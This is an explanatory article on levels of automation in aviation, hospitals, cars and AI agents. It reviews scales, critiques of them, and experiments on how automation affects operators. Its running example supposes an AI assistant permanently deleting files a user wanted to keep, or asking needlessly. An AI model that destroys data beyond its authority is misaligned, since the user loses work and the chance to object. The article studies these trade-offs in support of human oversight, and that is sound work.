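# Levels of automation and when a system should propose, ask or act

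## The choice between proposing, asking and acting

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person used to do. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) counts a device as automation whether it performs all or only part of a human operator's former function. Automation is often partial, so the people who design or approve a system must choose, at every step of the work, whether the machine acts alone, acts once somebody has agreed, or leaves the step to a person. Psychologists and engineers were studying that choice for air-traffic control by the early 1950s. The choice has arisen again with AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things.

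A user might tell an AI assistant, "Clean up the generated files in my Downloads folder", meaning files that software makes as a by-product, such as thumbnails. This example is adapted from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which uses a similar instruction to introduce a test of when AI agents check with their users. An assistant with access to the folder could respond to this instruction in four ways. It could list the files it classes as disposable and stop there. It could ask "May I delete these 40 files?" and wait. It could move them to the Trash, where the user can restore them for 30 days, or it could delete them permanently.

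To *propose* is to present one or more options and leave the person to choose and start the action. The list of 40 files is a proposal, and the files stay where they are until the user moves or deletes them. To *ask* is to wait for a person's answer before going on; once the user answers, the assistant does the deleting itself. To *act* is to carry out the step without waiting for anyone. Moving the files to the Trash and deleting them permanently are both acting, although a mistake does far more harm in the second case.

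To *defer* is to hand over the decision itself. The assistant defers if, for example, it clears the thumbnails but reports that it has left a folder of scanned contracts for the user to sort out. Deferring leaves the user with more work than asking does. A one-word reply to a question can be enough for the assistant to continue, but when it defers, the user has to work out what should happen to the contracts, and the assistant's part may be over.

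A single job usually mixes proposing, asking and acting. The assistant in the example reads the folder without asking, whatever it does next. Finer gradations are also possible. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gives a ten-level scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles.

Designers can also turn asking into a standing rule. Under *management by consent* the system acts only after a person approves, while under *management by exception* it acts unless a person vetoes in time. An assistant working by consent shows the user the 40 files and waits for approval. One working by exception announces that it will move the files to the Trash at six o'clock unless the user cancels. If the user is away all day, only the second assistant moves the files.

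*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, which does not require prior approval, when time pressure or workload was high or the task had low criticality. About 78% also reported that automation had surprised them. The preferences are self-reported, and pilots may not fly any better under the arrangement they prefer.

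### Asking for permission and asking for information

An assistant may need to stop and ask because it lacks a fact or because it may lack authority. If the user says "delete the old report" and the folder holds two files called final_report.pdf, the assistant asks which one the user means. In another case, the assistant has found a single thumbnail and knows that it is a generated file and that permanent deletion can't be undone. It has all the facts it needs but may lack authority, so it asks, "May I permanently delete this file?"

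Pochampally separates questions that ask for permission from questions that ask for a missing fact because they are resolved differently. A "yes" settles the question about the thumbnail but doesn't answer the one about the two reports. Permission also has to come from somebody entitled to give it, while a missing fact can come from any source, so the assistant might find out which report is older by checking the dates.

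A more capable system should need to ask fewer questions of fact, but its capability gives it no new authority. Questions of fact and authority can be hard to separate, because an instruction often gives some authority without spelling it out. "Clean up" plausibly covers moving files to the Trash, but it is doubtful that it covers deleting them permanently, and a system that reads instructions well will at least notice the doubt. Much of the difficulty in deciding when to ask comes from cases like this, where the user has authorised something without saying exactly what.

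### Where the question came from

Early work compared the abilities of people and machines. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan by ten psychologists for the American air-traffic system, listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

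The lists suggest giving each task to whichever side does it better. In the Downloads folder, the assistant would find and sort the files, since that work is fast and repetitive, and the user would decide which to keep. Fitts and colleagues were more cautious, however. They compared people with the machines of their day, warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might later build, and admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion.

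Critics objected to dividing tasks between people and machines at all. De Winter and Dodou (2011) trace the dispute in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Jordan argued in 1963 that describing people in terms that make them comparable with machines lets engineers replace them with machines, and that the two should complement each other instead. Later writers attacked what they called the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argued that using a computer's strength to remove a human weakness also changes the person's job and brings new weaknesses that designers often fail to foresee. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list.

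de Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend it. The list captures the main regularity of automation, they argue, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine performs it better, and the theories of complementarity give no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. They concede that some entries have dated; machine learning, for instance, had already brought inductive reasoning to computers. But they defend the list as a theory that explains choices engineers have already made, and they say outright that its aim is not to guide engineering decisions. Somebody who has a decision still to make gets less help from it. It also leaves out authority. The assistant may well be better than its user at recognising a generated thumbnail, and that does not entitle it to destroy one.

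By the 1980s, computers had led to a different view of the person's job, called *supervisory control*. A person sets the goals and starting conditions, watches, and steps in from time to time, while a computer does the detailed work through its own sensors and actuators. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares this to managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. Its simplest case is a lift with automatic doors, where an operator who sees a passenger about to enter presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

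In more elaborate systems, the supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. For example, a user might decide to free some disk space, write the instruction, check the progress, save one file from deletion and specify "thumbnails only" the next time.

A supervisor is meant to see only part of the work. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that nobody can be aware of everything that happens in a complex, semi-autonomous system, and that a supervisor might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. They therefore want the system to supply only what a particular decision needs, warn of conditions that may need attention, and suggest courses of action or set out the likely results of each. These requirements also describe a good proposal or question fairly well. Sheridan and Hennessy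 add that a supervisor who does not trust the system will spend extra time checking its low-level work, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

### What happens to the person who watches

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Fitts and colleagues described the idea without using the term. They wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it.

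The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who oversee a machine instead of doing the work lose their grasp of what is happening. *Automation*, a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires users to have an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge defines an irony as an outcome directly opposite to what one might expect. Designers who think the operator is unreliable try to remove the operator, but leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they generally include monitoring the automatic controls and taking over when those fail.

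Taking over is hard for somebody who has not been running the plant. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they use few actions and the output settles quickly. When novices do it, the output swings back and forth around the target. Unused skills decay, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may now perform like a novice just when skill is most needed, since having to take over usually means that something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge of the current state matters as much as skill. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in at once has no time for this.

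Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A deeper problem is that engineers install the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than the operator can, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

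Fitts and colleagues had taken the more radical view that, because people are poor monitors, machines should in general monitor people. They thought machines should make it impossible, for example, to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected some readers to disagree, and treated the question as one to test by experiment.

Bainbridge's paper draws on industrial practice and earlier studies and reports no new experiment. A Downloads folder is also an easier case than a reactor, where a fault can develop within seconds, because files can wait until the user has time to look at them. But the point about checking still applies. When the assistant asks "May I delete these 40 files?", it has processed all 40, and the user may not have opened any. The user can approve the deletion based on the file names or go through the folder,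 which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

### The two errors

Any policy for when to ask can produce two kinds of error. Pochampally calls it under-intervention when the system acts but should have asked, and over-intervention when it asks but should have acted.

Suppose the folder holds 200 files that look generated, and the user would want to keep 10 of them. An assistant that asks before deleting each file asks 200 questions, 190 of them needless, while one that never asks deletes all 200 files, including the 10 the user wanted. Asking only about files that the user has opened in the past month might produce 30 questions, 22 of them needless, and save 8 of the 10 files. Extending the period to three months would probably save another file but add more questions.

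The trade-off depends on how well the assistant can tell files apart. If it can also check whether a second copy exists somewhere else, it may be able to reduce both kinds of error. The two errors also differ in severity. A needless question takes a few seconds, while a lost file may be irreplaceable, unless the assistant used the Trash, in which case the user has 30 days to recover it. The count for the assistant that always asks assumes, optimistically, that the user reads all 200 questions with equal care. Somebody who has just approved the deletion of 150 thumbnails may well approve the next deletion too, even if the file is a signed contract.

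## The main scales of automation levels and how to place a system on them

A *level of automation* is how much of a given function a machine performs and how much say the person keeps. Engineers usually number the levels from low to high to describe systems briefly and compare them. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on underwater vehicles. Sheridan explains in a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a response to many people at the time thinking of a system as either automated or not.

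### Ten levels in two wordings

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) established a revised wording of the scale as the standard one. The table paraphrases both wordings and marks which levels correspond to proposing, asking and acting.

| Level | 1978 wording | 2000 wording | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person takes all decisions and actions | Person decides alone |
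| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives | Propose |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few | Propose |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | The computer suggests one alternative | Propose |
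| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Ask |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Act unless vetoed |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person | Act alone |
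| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked | Act alone |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person | Act alone |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | Act alone |

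Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the person hears about the action afterwards.

Four of the scale's ten levels describe a computer that acts alone, but only one covers requests for permission, whether the computer asks once a day or before every step. The scale has no level for questions of fact, because a computer that lacks a fact has not yet chosen an action for anyone to approve.

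The same system can sit at different levels in the 1978 and 2000 wordings, so anybody who quotes a level should say which wording they mean. At level 1 in the 1978 wording, a machine carries out the job, which makes sense for a vehicle that an operator steers from a distance. In the 2000 wording, level 1 means no help from the machine. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, keeps the machine's role in its own revised wording, where the person does everything except the machine's actual operation. A program that lists five routes and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 wording, but the 2000 wording has separate levels for a shortlist and for a single suggestion, and none for the two together. A system that gives its operator three seconds to object meets the 2000 wording of level 6, but three seconds is unlikely to count as the "plenty of time" that the 1978 wording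 requires.

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), adds a level that he and his colleagues had found missing in 1998. At level 6.5, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without giving them a chance to veto it. The person at least knows why the machine has started to move.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Much of the work on a task comes before anybody chooses an action. Inagaki divides a person's part into perceiving, understanding the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out, and he notes that the ten levels concern only choosing and carrying out. Parasuraman and colleagues extended the idea of levels to the whole sequence. They distinguish four types of function, which later writers usually call stages:

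- *Information acquisition* is gathering data, including filtering it and drawing attention to part of it.
- *Information analysis* is combining the data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast.
- *Decision and action selection* is choosing what to do.
- *Action implementation* is doing it.

Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system's description is a profile of four levels. These levels can differ widely. For example, a doctor can enter a diagnosis and let a program choose the treatment, or choose the treatment after a program makes the diagnosis. But a system that decides to act without waiting for anyone must also be able to carry out the action, so the highest level of selection requires a high level of implementation.

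Parasuraman and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing the levels:

1. Divide the work into the four stages and identify what a machine could do at each.
2. Give each stage a provisional level.
3. Predict what those levels would do to the people involved. These *primary criteria* are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (failing to check a machine because it is usually right) and loss of skill. Change any level that does badly.
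4. Assess the levels that remain against the *secondary criteria*, which include how reliable the automation is, what a wrong decision or action would cost, and how easily the system fits in with others.
5. Go through the criteria again after any change, because a new level at one stage can affect people's work at another.

Suppose that in earlier tests operators did better with level 4 than by hand, but worse above level 6. The primary criteria would leave levels 4 to 6 as options. If the automation is unreliable or a mistake could have serious consequences, the secondary criteria would then favour level 4 or 5, where nothing happens without the person's approval.

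The effects on people come first because automation changes their work and can add to it, for instance by making them coordinate with the machine. The word "secondary" can mislead, though. A wrong drug dose can kill a patient, and a designer shouldn't give that risk less weight than a nurse's workload just because it comes up at step 4.

### A hospital system as an example

Imagine a system for patients who receive a strong painkiller through a drip. Too much of the drug slows their breathing.

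| Stage | What the system does | What the staff do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Measures breathing and blood oxygen all night and sounds an alert when either is abnormal | Respond to the alert | High |
| Information analysis | Combines the readings with the drug record and names the most likely cause | Examine the patient and accept or reject the diagnosis | Medium |
| Decision and action selection | Suggests one change of dose | Choose the dose | Low (level 4 of the ten) |
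| Action implementation | Delivers the chosen dose through an infusion pump | Set the pump, and stop it if necessary | High |

On the ten-level scale, the whole system is at level 4 if a doctor sets the pump by hand and at level 5 if pressing "approve" sends the new dose straight to the pump. A system that only calculates the dose, with doctors making every diagnosis, would also be at level 5 if it sent approved doses to the pump. But a doctor who approves a dose from the first system also accepts the computer's diagnosis.

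The primary criteria support a high level of automation for information acquisition, since no nurse can watch the breathing of twenty patients all night. Complacency is a bigger worry at the analysis stage. If the system's diagnoses have been right for months, a doctor may start accepting them without examining the patient. Among the secondary criteria, reliability needs to be considered together with the consequences of errors. A sensor that slips off a finger causes a false alert, which does little harm if the system can only make suggestions but could do a lot if the system changes the dose itself.

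Choosing a treatment also differs in kind from making a diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time, whereas a recommended treatment depends partly on how one weighs the harm of treating somebody needlessly against the harm of leaving them untreated. The system's designers may weigh these harms differently from the doctor or the patient, so a doctor can have good reason to reject advice based on a correct diagnosis. This is an argument for automating selection less than the other stages.

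A system can have different levels of automation for different actions, so placing it on a scale requires specifying the action. For example, a hospital might let a painkiller pump cut the dose when the patient's breathing falls below a set limit and then alert a nurse, which is level 7, but require a doctor's approval for any increase, which is level 5. The increase needs approval because a needless one could be fatal, whereas a needless cut would leave the patient in pain for a few minutes.

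Profiles also make it possible to compare systems by their *degree of automation*, an ordering that combines level and stage. If one system's levels are (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) and another's are (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄), the first has a higher degree of automation when none of its levels is lower than the other's at the same stage and at least one is higher. Researchers also count automation of a later stage as more than the same level of automation at an earlier one, partly because the earlier stages are usually automated too. The hospital system has a higher degree of automation with the dose-cutting function than without it. But a system that monitors at a high level and selects at a low one can't be ranked against a system that does the reverse, because nobody has a common unit for monitoring and selecting.

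### Scales for control tasks, ships and cars

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) presents a different ten-level scale, meant for a wide range of mental and manual control tasks. Each level assigns four functions to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
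| 1 Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
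| 9 Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In a "rigid system", the person has the final say but can only pick from the computer's list, like a doctor who can choose among three doses but can't enter a fourth. The 1978 scale obscures this limit, but separating the generation of options from the selection makes it clear.

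A higher level number doesn't always mean that the computer does a larger share of the work. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options, but the person regains sole charge of selecting one. So neither level is higher under the rule for comparing profiles. The same is true of levels 3 and 4, and of levels 7 and 8. If people do worse at level 7 than at level 6, an experimenter can't simply attribute the difference to more automation.

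SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) defines driving levels from 0 to 5, based mainly on who drives and who must be ready to take over. At level 0 the driver does everything, although the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car helps with some basic tasks. At level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes in limited situations while the driver stays fully alert. At level 3 the car takes full control under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over within a set time. A level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas and weather conditions, and a level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

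Proposing and asking for approval hardly appear on the SAE scale, since a car can't seek consent each time it brakes. The closest equivalent is the request to take over at level 3, which in the terms used so far is deferring with a deadline. SAE level 3 therefore differs from level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer only makes suggestions.

Even the SAE levels are not always easy to apply. A table in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) gives automatic emergency braking as an example of level 1, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition of the SAE standard excludes emergency braking from its classification.

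The National Academies compare several competing scales for ships. A "delegated" vessel under the British industry code announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Under the guidelines of Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, a "human delegated" system must wait for a person to confirm its decisions. A buyer who specified "delegated" control without naming the scale could get management by exception when they wanted management by consent. According to the British code, levels may also differ between functions on the same ship, and the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, allows for a ship's degree of autonomy to change during a voyage.

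### AI agents: who authorises and what the agent can reach

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one session, so a scale that describes a single decision fits it awkwardly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names five levels after the user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts these levels to regulated work and illustrates them with tasks from a government office.

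| User's role | How the work proceeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user gives commands, and the agent carries out a specific sub-task | The agent finds and summarises the rules an official has asked about |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent work back and forth on the same material | The agent drafts a permit assessment, and the official edits it |
| Consultant | The agent leads the planning and pauses to confirm the direction | The agent asks which statutes to prioritise in a review |
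| Approver | The agent does the work and pauses before consequential actions | The agent prepares a case file and waits for sign-off before entering it in the record |
| Observer | The agent works on its own while the user monitors and can intervene | Compliance checks run from start to finish, and a supervisor reviews the exceptions |

An agent asks a consultant for direction and an approver for permission, a distinction the 1978 scale doesn't make. On that scale, an agent with an approver would be at level 5 for its consequential actions and at level 7 or above for everything else. The level for a given action therefore depends on whether it counts as consequential, which isn't clear from the role's name. None of the five roles includes a timed veto. An observer can intervene, but the agent doesn't have to announce an action and wait before taking it.

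Feng and colleagues use *autonomy* to mean how far an agent is designed to work without its user. The designer decides this, so a highly capable model can still run with the user as operator. *Agency* is what the agent is able to do, which depends largely on its tools. Safin and Balta add a five-level scale for agency. At level 1, the agent only reasons and writes from the material it receives. At level 2, it has safe local tools, and at level 3, it can read outside sources but can't change them. At level 4, it can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5, ones that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

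On this view, whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it needs approval. In the Downloads folder example, moving files to the Trash is roughly a level 4 action and deleting them permanently is a level 5 action. A user's approval doesn't make the deletion easier to reverse.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as independent. Safin and Balta object that the two are linked in practice. They argue that as an agent gains autonomy, a person has fewer chances to correct its errors, so its agency should shrink to what it can handle reliably by itself. These positions are compatible, since a designer can set the two separately and still find that some combinations are unsafe. Safin and Balta consider an agent with powerful tools workable if a person triggers every step, and an agent that monitors new legislation by itself workable if it can only read. They consider an agent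 that files contracts entirely by itself the hardest to deploy. They support this with worked examples and a sketch of which combinations are preferable, but they don't measure how quickly agency should shrink as autonomy grows.

Placing an agent on the agency scale takes judgement too. The example monitoring agent counts as read-only, even though it posts briefings to an internal dashboard, because the dashboard is not an official record. A security officer might well call that post a change to an outside system.

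### Objections to levels

Critics have long objected that a single scale of levels can't describe how people and machines work together, and airlines' experience supports this objection. According to a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines began with rigidly defined levels in a simple hierarchy. With experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

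Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues go further in *Coactive Design* (2014). They argue that dividing up the functions leaves out interdependence, meaning that people and machines often need each other's help within one task. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. In the hospital, the monitor may pick up a slow fall in oxygen while the nurse notices that the patient is confused, and neither observation is enough alone. This arrangement can accurately be labelled a "medium" level of information analysis, but a designer can't work out from that label what the nurse and the system should show each other.

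Defenders of levels reply that they don't need a single scale. The 2000 model already has four, and Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one design choice alongside which function to automate and when, and lets it change over time. Kaber, in *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), concedes that existing models may describe operators in complex systems poorly and says researchers should also consider teamwork and trust. He still wants to keep levels and make them more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for descriptions of how people respond to each level, and cites his own more detailed version of the SAE levels as an example.

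Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They suspect that if researchers keep adding scales for each stage, function and situation, the result will describe individual cases without giving designers a general prediction to use. They also doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to complex workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection is serious for anyone who wants to predict an operator's performance from a level of automation. It matters less to someone who only wants to describe how a particular pump works.

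Shneiderman (2020) objects instead, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that the scales make every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposes rating automation and human control separately, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because they must act too fast for anybody to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation. Shneiderman admits that his textbook used to present a single line from human control to automation.

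Shneiderman knows the four-stage model and thinks it still implies that full automation is the goal. That reading is hard to reconcile with the model's procedure, under which a designer lowers a level that harms people's performance. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Whether more automation means less human control depends largely on what control means. Shneiderman is right about whole tasks, since the surgeon gains control over the cut by giving up control of the small movements that produce it. But the older scale is right about single decisions, because a machine either waits for approval before an action or does not, and moving from level 5 to level 6 takes some control away from the person.

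The critics disagree about what should replace levels. Johnson and colleagues want designers to support joint activity between people and machines, while Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates or partners.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels. In a report that Shneiderman quotes, the board called them "attractive" but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. It wanted the department to stop debating definitions of levels and consider instead which people in the chain of command share a task with the machine, how the work changes over the course of a mission, and what a design gives up in exchange for its benefits. Jamieson and Skraaning report that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop with oil-drilling engineers asked whether anybody there found levels useful,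 nobody said yes.

Kaber responds to such calls by saying that levels are "handy", that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that discarding them without a replacement would be unwise. He also cites the SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model which predicts badly isn't handy, and that researchers can reject a theory before they have another. They also note that Kaber himself calls the SAE standard a social construct. Widespread use shows that manufacturers and regulators want a common vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that the vocabulary leads to safer cars. Sheridan makes a more modest defence in his textbook, saying that the scale in the 1978 report was never intended as guidance for design.

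### Describing a system and choosing its level

The scales describe a system reasonably well if the person using them is specific. A good description would be that, on the 2000 wording, the pump is at level 5 for dose increases and level 7 for emergency cuts, and that it relies on a computer's diagnosis in both cases. "The pump is at level 5" is a poor description because it leaves out most of this. A description of an AI agent should also cover what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. With that much detail, a hospital can compare two products or notice that a software update has moved an action from level 5 to level 6.

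Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but the decision depends on the model's criteria, which can conflict. For example, a higher level of automation may reduce a nurse's workload but also leave the nurse less aware of the patient's condition, and the model has no rule for trading one against the other.

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether the pump should wait for a doctor's approval before it cuts a dose, or cut the dose after 30 seconds unless the doctor objects. The scale puts the second option one level higher. To choose between them, the hospital would need to know how often the alarm is false, how much harm a needless cut does, how quickly a patient can deteriorate, and how long a doctor usually takes to answer at night.

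## How a higher degree of automation changes human performance

The hospital choosing between those two pumps also needs to know how each would affect its doctors. If doctors have to approve every dose cut, they have a reason to check the patient's readings first. They have less reason to check if they know the pump will act after 30 seconds anyway, and they may be slower to react when it makes a mistake.

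The *lumberjack hypothesis* predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls.

Bainbridge described how people's skill and attention fade under automation, and the lumberjack hypothesis adds that the problem grows with the degree of automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, also notes that people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions a machine chose, so they may notice a failure without understanding it. Wickens predicts that the first failure will be the worst because people don't expect it.

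### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments since 1990 that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), in fields such as aviation and process control. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts used rank orders instead. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then by results, for example from worst performance to best. They treated two conditions as tied if their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

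*Kendall's tau* measures how well two such orders agree. It compares every possible pair of conditions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, medium automation and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions. If performance improves at each step, the more automated condition does better in all three pairs and tau is +1. If performance is best with medium automation and worst with manual work, the more automated condition does better in two pairs and worse in one, so tau is +.33. If both automated conditions beat manual work but tie with each other, the usual correction for ties gives a tau of +.82.

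Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, but not how far. An experiment gets a tau of −1 whether operators took two seconds longer at each step or crashed more and more often. The analysts then averaged the taus, giving each experiment equal weight regardless of how many people took part, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
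|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result. Twelve of the 16 experiments showed it, three showed no difference and one showed a decline. Workload fell as automation increased in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The average effect on workload just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

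In the second row of the table, "failure" means that the automation stopped completely and operators had to do its job by hand. If the automation kept running but gave wrong advice, and operators followed it, the analysts counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness instead. The figure of −.34 therefore excludes cases where a system keeps running with a confident but wrong answer, which are a more likely problem than a complete stop for the assistant cleaning up a Downloads folder.

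In the analysts' view, every increase in automation brings some gain in routine work and some extra risk after a failure, so a designer has to decide how much of the gain to give up to reduce the risk. They doubted that a medium level could bring most of the benefit with little added risk, as some earlier researchers had hoped.

### Three of the experiments

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied a navigation task that people did with an *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They compared five arrangements, in which people worked by hand, received advice, approved the system's decisions, could veto them, or left everything to the system. When the expert system later failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this was associated with lower situation awareness. The meta-analysis gives the experiment a tau of −.84 for both measures.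 Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out. Their results favoured the middle levels and are one source of the hope that the 2014 analysts later doubted.

Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment comes closer to testing the difference between informing and proposing. In it, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* that described the icing, and nine had a *command display* that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and wrong commands harmed performance more than wrong descriptions.

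The pilots with the command display still flew the aircraft and could ignore its advice, so the display only proposed actions. The experiment is evidence that a proposal can be risky even if the machine never acts. It is not part of the −.34 in the table because the displays gave wrong information but never broke down completely.

Wickens describes a third experiment, in which people steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles, a difficult task that astronauts train for at length. Participants steered by hand, followed an orange line that showed the correct path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly, then completed six more trials in which it also worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The alarm for nearby hazards also failed.

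Speed and accuracy improved with each step up in automation while everything worked. On the seventh trial, when the automation failed, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often for people using the autopilot. The orange line provided some of the autopilot's benefit and did little harm when it was wrong. This supports having a system inform people rather than act for them, although the experiment tested only one kind of failure, and most people who use a system for months will see it go wrong more than once.

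### Is there a boundary between analysing and choosing?

The 2014 analysts also proposed a *critical boundary* in the four stages of automation, between machines that only gather and analyse information and those that also help to select an action or carry one out. They argued that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine does some or all of the choosing for them.

A separate analysis covered six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed the boundary between informing and selecting an action. The average tau rose from +.51 to +.68 for routine performance and fell from −.34 to −.90 for manual performance after a failure. On these figures, the trade-off between the two is much steeper for a machine that selects an action than for one that only informs.

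The −.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's 2012 experiment and one that the same researchers published in 2011. In the analysts' table, only these two have a value for manual performance after a failure. The values are −.82 and −1, which average −.91. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment is among the four without a value.

Two experiments by one team can't establish a boundary that holds across aviation, medicine and industry. They also strongly influence the general result. The other seven experiments on manual performance after a failure have an average tau of about −.17, which would not be significantly different from zero in the analysts' own test. The analysts identified the boundary in a follow-up analysis, which is another reason to treat it as a hypothesis to test.

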